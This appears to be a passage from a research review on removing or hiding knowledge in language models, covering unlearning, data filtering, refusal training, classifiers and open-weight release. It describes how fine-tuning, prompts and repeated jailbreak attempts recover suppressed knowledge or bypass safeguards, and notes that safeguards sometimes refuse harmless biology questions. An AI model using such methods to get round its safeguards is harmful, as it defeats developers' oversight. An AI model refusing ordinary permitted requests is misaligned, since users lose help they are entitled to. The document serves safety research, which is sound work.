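Even a developer who knows the exact passage may fail to remove it. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on passages that the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo had memorized. Before unlearning, the model could recite the next 50 tokens of a passage when given 50. After unlearning by gradient ascent (training that raises the loss on a text) or by fine-tuning a small share of the weights, it recited an average of about 20 tokens when given the original prompt. With varied prompts, the average rose to between 31 and 36 tokens, and the share of passages it could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%.

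The researchers tried about 1,000 varied prompts for each passage and took the best result. But extra attempts alone are unlikely to make a model produce 50 correct tokens of a passage it has lost. A third method, which deletes selected neurons, held up better but often left the model repeating itself. Huang and colleagues conclude that recitation relies on many of the same mechanisms as ordinary language, so a developer cannot remove a passage from a model without also affecting its ordinary language.

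### Removal and suppression

Deeb and Roger define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. If the Harrowmere page had named another architect, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning process, and I is mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one quantity from another. If anything about the answer can still be learned from the weights, the fact is only hidden and could come back.

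Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger designed a test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If unlearning removed the facts, retraining on some of them should not help the model recall the others. But if unlearning only taught the model to fail on questions of this kind, retraining can reverse that failure for every fact at once.

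Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. Deeb and Roger scored each method by its recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers. This was when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. The figure slightly overstates recovery because the questions had four options. If the original model scored 80%, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about 31% from guessing. A rate of 88% would then mean that 82% of the accuracy above guessing came back. Stronger unlearning often failed to remove the knowledge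 too, even when it badly damaged the rest of the model.

Facts that Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. They taught the model invented birthdays, then tried to remove them with three unlearning methods. The recovery rate was still high after RMU but below 35% after the other two, which is close to what guessing would produce if the model had known nearly all the birthdays before unlearning. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model more superficially than pretraining does. A model might also store a fact superficially if it sees it only once in pretraining, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because it used one set of birthdays and trained the model on them heavily.

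These results conflict with an earlier sign that unlearning had worked. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers from an unlearned model's activations. The probes did little better than chance, which Li and colleagues took as evidence that the knowledge was not merely hidden. Deeb and Roger reply that such probes detect only what is in the activations. RMU scrambles the activations by design, so the probes can fail while the weights still hold the answer.

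Their own test also has limits. A method that hid each fact separately might pass it without removing anything. The test also covers only facts that reveal nothing about one another, so it leaves out skills such as programming, which do not divide into independent pieces.

Later work mostly supports the view that unlearning hides knowledge. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its activations on target text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. Circuit breaking matched filtering in ordinary tests and slightly beat it on multiple-choice questions. But when they fine-tuned the models on general encyclopedia text, the circuit-broken model's knowledge of the target domain quickly returned, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Encyclopedia text is unlikely to have taught specialized biology to one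 model and not the other, so the circuit-broken model had probably kept that knowledge.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports similar results for RMU, including that the removed knowledge returns after fine-tuning on a handful of unrelated examples. It attributes part of the problem to methods that leave a model at a sharp minimum of the loss, where even a small change to the weights undoes the unlearning. Newer methods train the model to withstand the worst small change that the training program can find. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes another sturdier method, but tests it only against further training and warns developers not to treat it as a complete guarantee.

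Suppression can still be useful when a company keeps the weights on its own servers. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for such models, whose users cannot freely retrain them. Deeb and Roger agree that safety may require only that information is hard enough to reach, but they object that developers have repeatedly overestimated how hard it is to reach.

### How much training restores the knowledge

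Further training on target-domain text can restore removed knowledge. How much training this takes matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can train them. Three studies compare filtering with methods applied after pretraining, but they use different models and subjects and measure recovery differently.

| Study | Model and subject | Sign of recovery | Method applied after pretraining | Filtering |
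|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, biology related to weapons | Accuracy on WMDP questions | Circuit breaking: less than a tenth as resistant | Resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology in Wikipedia | Same loss as an unfiltered model | RMU: 13 million tokens | 85 million tokens (biology filter) or 92 million (strict filter) |
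| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Same loss as an unfiltered model | RMU: the baseline for comparison | 1.5 times as many tokens (documents), 3 times (masking) or 13 times (token removal) |

Shilov and colleagues' result fits the distinction between hidden and missing knowledge. Their training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology. The models trained on filtered data needed roughly two-thirds of that amount to catch up, as if they were learning much of the subject for the first time, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. SGTM, the method Shilov and colleagues developed, confines knowledge of a subject to weights that the developer later deletes. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens, the same as the model trained on strictly filtered data.

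The figure of 13 from Rathi and Radford applies only to their strongest filter. RMU's disadvantage against ordinary document filtering was small, though it grew with model size. The RMU model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but it improved almost as soon as fine-tuning began. A bad score just after unlearning is therefore a poor guide to how long the effect will last.

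O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering and circuit breaking each make up for some of the other's weaknesses. Unlike a filtered model, a circuit-broken model usually cannot use a passage in its prompt to answer questions about the target domain. None of their models withstood further training combined with a passage in the prompt.

The amount of retraining needed to restore removed knowledge is a measure for whole domains. It means much less for a single fact, because anyone who has the cycling post can put it in a prompt instead of retraining the model on it. Deeb and Roger's test is more relevant to an isolated document, because the model has to recover facts that aren't in the retraining data.

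### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi tried to combine the strengths of filtering and unlearning. Their method, DETER, suppresses a subject while the model is still learning everything else. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranking pages, which held 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages.

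They measured how many tokens of medical papers brought each model to the loss of an unfiltered one. In their comparison, they applied RMU to a model that they had already filtered:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
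| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest model size, relearning took about 20 times as much training with DETER as with filtering alone. The model's loss on general text was almost the same as that of an unfiltered model, but it did noticeably worse on biology questions. The trend with size is promising, but Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression in the largest model, so the models differed in more than size.

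Recovery takes very little training. Even 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the largest model trained on. Shilov and colleagues' filtered models, which were about the size of the second-smallest here, needed hundreds of times as many tokens to recover as Glarou and Jaggi's did. Much of this gap is probably due to the choice of test. Shilov and colleagues compared their models with one that had trained on the same kind of encyclopedia articles as the test. Glarou and Jaggi trained on web pages but tested on medical papers, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such papers are written. Comparing token counts across studies is therefore not a reliable way to judge which safeguard is stronger.

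Glarou and Jaggi also point out that when the classifier misses a document, the model trains on it normally and the document is left out of the text used for suppression. DETER can then weaken what the model learned from that document only if the effect spreads beyond the suppression text. The effect did spread to medical papers and exam questions outside that text, but the researchers did not vary the classifier's accuracy or track facts from individual missed pages. A false alarm can also lead the training program to push the model away from harmless knowledge.

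### Filtering in biological sequence models

Models of proteins and genomes provide some of the strongest evidence against relying on filtering. In the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained without viral data, fine-tuning on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance. Fine-tuning cost more for larger models, but even at 3 billion parameters it took only about $47 to $79 of rented computing time.

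They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, assuming someone already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The two filters are therefore about equally cheap to undo at the largest sizes tested, even though O'Brien and colleagues present theirs as durable. Much of the disagreement is about how hard a safeguard should be to remove. Filtering lasts far longer than unlearning, but at this cost it will not stop someone who has the data and the skill.

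The protein models did not recover especially quickly when measured in tokens. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the largest model needed 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens to recover, several times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. Maiwald and colleagues did not test unlearning, so their results do not show that unlearning would have lasted as long.

Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left viruses that infect people out of its training data, recovered much faster. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that after 50 steps of further training, the 7-billion-parameter version could predict the sequences of such viruses about as well as harmless sequences from its original data. Even before this training, probes found useful signals in the model at a level comparable to an unfiltered protein model. This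 suggests that Evo 2 had inferred some of the missing information from the sequences that remained, but it does not show that the filter had no effect, because the two models differ in design and data.

The recovered ability was modest. The model's scores for the effects of mutations correlated at only about 0.2 with laboratory results, which Wei, Siegel and Henderson consider far too low for reliable misuse.

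### Why missing information does not guarantee resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model does not guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. Different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs and contain the same information, yet respond differently to further training, so a guarantee based on information alone has to hold for the set that learns fastest. Rosati and colleagues also construct an artificial model that contains no information about the answers and still learns them in one step.

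Rosati and colleagues then retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models. After fine-tuning, the original filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the questions used for fine-tuning, and the original unfiltered model reached 68.9%. When they changed the filtered model's weights before fine-tuning, in a way that left its outputs the same, it reached 69.3%. A similar change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own.

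That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. A model can raise its accuracy on the fine-tuning questions by memorizing their answers. On questions held out of fine-tuning, the altered filtered model scored 54%, compared with 60% for the original unfiltered model. The difference is uncertain because each model had only three runs, but filtering may have had a real effect. The runs also lasted only 293 steps, while O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000. The retest does show that slow recovery under one kind of training doesn't prove that a model will resist other kinds.

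Rosati and colleagues also analyze a single exposure, using a model with just one weight, θ, which starts at 0. The model trains once on an example whose answer Y is either +1 or −1, then on n harmless examples whose answer is 0. With a learning rate of η, the weight ends at:

θ = η × (1 − η)ⁿ × Y

If η is 0.1 and 50 harmless examples follow the exposure, θ is about +0.0005 or −0.0005. The model's output is almost exactly what it would have been without the exposure, but the sign of θ still reveals the answer. The old exposure barely speeds up relearning, because it has removed only 0.05% of the original error, while each new step on the example at the same learning rate removes a tenth of the remaining error. If the exposure had come last, it would have saved one full step.

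Rounding and the effects of other training text could erase such a faint trace in a real model. But Rosati and colleagues saw a similar effect of timing in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, which tended to relearn material faster when it had first appeared later in training. The contents of a missed document may therefore be easier to restore after unlearning if the document came near the end of training.

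## What refusal training and output checks can do

A developer who cannot remove a fact from a model can still try to stop the model from revealing it, either with refusal training or with separate programs that check requests and answers and block some. Both methods can work even if nobody noticed the document the fact came from.

### How refusal training works

In the simplest version of refusal training, a developer fine-tunes a model on questions about Harrowmere paired with short refusals and questions about other subjects paired with normal answers. The refusals make the model more likely to start its reply to a Harrowmere question with something like "I can't help with that", and the normal answers keep it from refusing everything. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a grading system rewards it for refusing harmful requests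 and helping with others.

Refusal training and output checks don't require the model to forget that Varnholt designed the bridge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites evidence that safety fine-tuning often suppresses a model's abilities without removing them.

Refusal also seems to use little of what a model has learned. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that in OLMo, moral judgements drew on a broad range of moral information, while refusals depended mainly on a single signal of harm. A model could therefore know enough to work out that a request is dangerous and still comply because that signal is weak. A strong signal doesn't guarantee refusal either, since users could talk gpt-oss out of refusing even when it had detected the harm.

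### How classifiers check requests and answers

A separate classifier does not depend on the model's decision to refuse. Anthropic trains its classifiers to recognize what to block, using artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what its models may help with. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making certain banned chemicals.

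Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computation by 23.7% and made the system refuse another 0.38% of harmless requests.

The first version checked requests and answers separately, but an answer can look harmless without its question. "Ilse Varnholt" is only a name until someone asks who designed the bridge. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore built a system that considers both together while the model is writing. It works in two stages:

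1. A linear probe, which reads the model's own activations, screens every exchange at almost no extra cost.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a more powerful classifier examines it too, and the system combines their scores to decide whether to block it.

False alarms from the probe are tolerable because it only passes exchanges on for a closer look. The full system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic and added about 1% to computing costs.

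In the newer test, testers found one attack that counted as high-risk in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the first version. At the earlier rate, they would have found three or four, so the system has probably improved, but the numbers are small. Experts outside the main testing programme also broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These tests provide little evidence about isolated facts. An attack counted as high-risk only if it produced harmful answers to more than five of eight questions, each scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's answer. An attack that extracted only the name of Harrowmere's architect would not have counted as high-risk.

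Attacks that get past the checks can also make a model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 49% with one kind of attack and to 32% with another. That loss would probably interfere more with a long technical task than with recalling a two-word name.

Safeguards can have a low rate of false alarms overall but a much higher rate among people who ask about biology. When a biology question triggered the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the system switched to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced these switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The update was meant to help people with everyday questions about symptoms or laboratory results, so the earlier safeguards had evidently caught many harmless requests.

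Anthropic can also adjust these restrictions without training a separate model for each group of users. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks.

### What each defence must recognise

The developer does not know about the cycling holiday post, which is the only page that names Varnholt. Each defence has to detect something different to keep the model from revealing her name.

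| Defence | What it must recognise | Can it protect the fact in the cycling post? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The document, before training | Only if the filter catches the post |
| Unlearning | The knowledge, from examples of it | Only if the effect spreads from other text about Harrowmere |
| Refusal training | The request | Yes, if the model recognises the question as one to refuse |
| Classifier | The request, the answer or both | Yes, if it recognises that the exchange breaks a rule |

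A developer can write a rule against revealing who designed Harrowmere's bridges without knowing the answer or which page contains it. The rule also applies if the model infers the name from two permitted pages or finds it with a search tool. Filtering the training data cannot prevent either. This is a major advantage of the classifiers that Jerry Wei preferred to filtering.

The rule still has to cover the right subject. A developer who never realised that the depth of the bridge's piles was sensitive may not have written a rule against revealing it. A question that the rule covers can also be hard to recognise. Someone planning a cycling holiday might ask whom to thank for the lovely crossing on the northern route, without mentioning architecture or Harrowmere.

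Refusals and classifiers also have to work every time someone asks, whereas a filter has to catch a document only once. If each attempt to get past a safeguard has a probability q of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 4.4%, the success rate against Anthropic's first classifiers, 16 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are correlated, because variations on a failed approach may also fail and an approach that works once may keep working.

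A developer that monitors its model can also notice repeated attempts, restrict a user's access and improve the classifier. Correcting a filter's mistake after pretraining is much harder, because the model has already trained on the document.

### Why published weights change the balance

All of this assumes that the developer controls access to the model. Users of an open-weight model can switch off a separate classifier. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so its effect remains after release, but a small amount of further training can often remove it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A company that fine-tunes the model on harmless data for its own business may also weaken the refusals by accident.

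Tse and colleagues still see some value in releasing a classifier with the weights. It can prevent accidental misuse, deter people with little technical skill and give other developers a starting point for their own safeguards.

The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to rely more on what it does before release, such as filtering the training data. It can also delay releasing the weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company that produced the framework with Concordia AI, did this with GLM-5.3 because of concerns about misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The delay gave Z.AI time to find problems while it could still restrict access, but it could no longer do so once people could download the model.

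Keeping the weights private does not remove every risk, because some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites research in which outsiders used such a service to remove a closed model's refusal training. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, the company can inspect the fine-tuning data, check the resulting model's answers and withdraw the service.

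### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

Filtering and refusal training might interfere with each other, because a model that has learned nothing about a dangerous subject may not recognise a request it should refuse. It might therefore seem safer to teach the model about the danger and then train it in how to respond.

Experiments with toxic language give this argument some support. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The models trained with forum text wrote more toxic text at first but were easier to correct.

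They tried several corrections. Steering shifts some of the model's activations away from toxicity while it writes. Preference training teaches the model to favour better-rated replies over worse ones. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good replies. The table shows toxicity scores on one test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better:

| Forum text in pretraining | No correction | Weak steering | Preference training | Supervised fine-tuning |
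|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| 10% | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 | 37.6 |

The forum text made a large difference to steering and preference training but very little to supervised fine-tuning. These corrections affected the models' general language ability about as much with the forum text as without it. The advantage in steering began to shrink when there was more than 10% forum text.

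The researchers also tested resistance to jailbreaks. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the model trained with forum text and 46% against the other. The test used only 200 prompts, so the difference could be due to chance.

Rathi and Radford found a different pattern when they filtered out medical knowledge. They fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse common health questions but answer general requests normally. They repeated this refusal training three times for each model and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

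- The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of general requests.
- The model trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model and also answered general requests normally.
- The model trained with document filtering refused general requests almost as often as health questions, so it had not learned the distinction well.

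In a variation, the researchers trained the models to refuse with a single symbol instead of a sentence. Token removal again made the models refuse substantially more health questions than no filtering did, while document filtering did slightly worse than no filtering.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered model learns to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. If it has never trained on medical terms, it can learn to refuse when they appear. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way because insults use ordinary words in a hostile context, and the model has seen most of those words elsewhere.

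This explanation also fits the differences between the filters. Token masking leaves medical words in the model's training input, and document filtering leaves scattered medical passages in the data, so neither makes medicine completely unfamiliar to the model. The experiment did not test whether this was why these two filters worked less well.

A model that refuses unfamiliar subjects could also refuse harmless questions, because a rare hobby could be just as unfamiliar to it as medicine. The experiment does not rule this out, since its general requests did not focus on harmless subjects missing from the training data. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to answer questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

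A separate classifier avoids much of the problem because it can have knowledge that the main model lacks. The low-compute probe in Anthropic's newer system is less independent, since it relies on the main model's activations. But Rathi and Radford found that probes could distinguish medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Filtering may therefore leave enough information for such a probe to work, at least for a subject as broad as medicine.

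### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a target subject, can usually keep a filtered model from using a passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their filtered models by training small sets of added weights at six layers. In some versions, they also disturbed the model's activations to bring out unwanted knowledge, then trained the model to suppress it.

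They compared filtering alone, circuit breaking alone and the two together:

- When the prompt included sample questions with correct answers, filtering alone protected the models less well than circuit breaking alone. The combination resisted these prompts.
- When the researchers altered the activations directly to recover biology knowledge, the combination was more resistant than either method alone.
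- When the researchers fine-tuned the models on biology text, adding circuit breaking gave at most a slight improvement over filtering.

Filtering combined with circuit breaking still failed when the model was fine-tuned and then given a passage in the prompt. This is probably because the fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and the passage supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Anyone with the weights can carry out both steps. If a company serves the model without offering fine-tuning, its users can supply a passage but cannot retrain the model.

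O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive scientific material only when a trusted user needs it. This works only if the model can still use the material it reads. Circuit breaking is designed to prevent that, so a provider planning this setup might prefer to leave it out.

The experiment included no refusal training or separate classifier, and the models answered multiple-choice questions instead of chatting with users. Rathi and Radford argue from their own results that filtering and later safeguards can reinforce each other, and they recommend using several layers of safeguards.

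Those layers provide less protection against a document that the filter missed than they seem to. If a classifier fails to stop 4.4% of attempts, an attempt still has a 4.4% chance of getting past it once the model has learned Varnholt's name from the cycling post. If the filter misses 2% of documents, multiplying the two rates gives only 0.09%, but this understates the risk because the filter has already missed the post.
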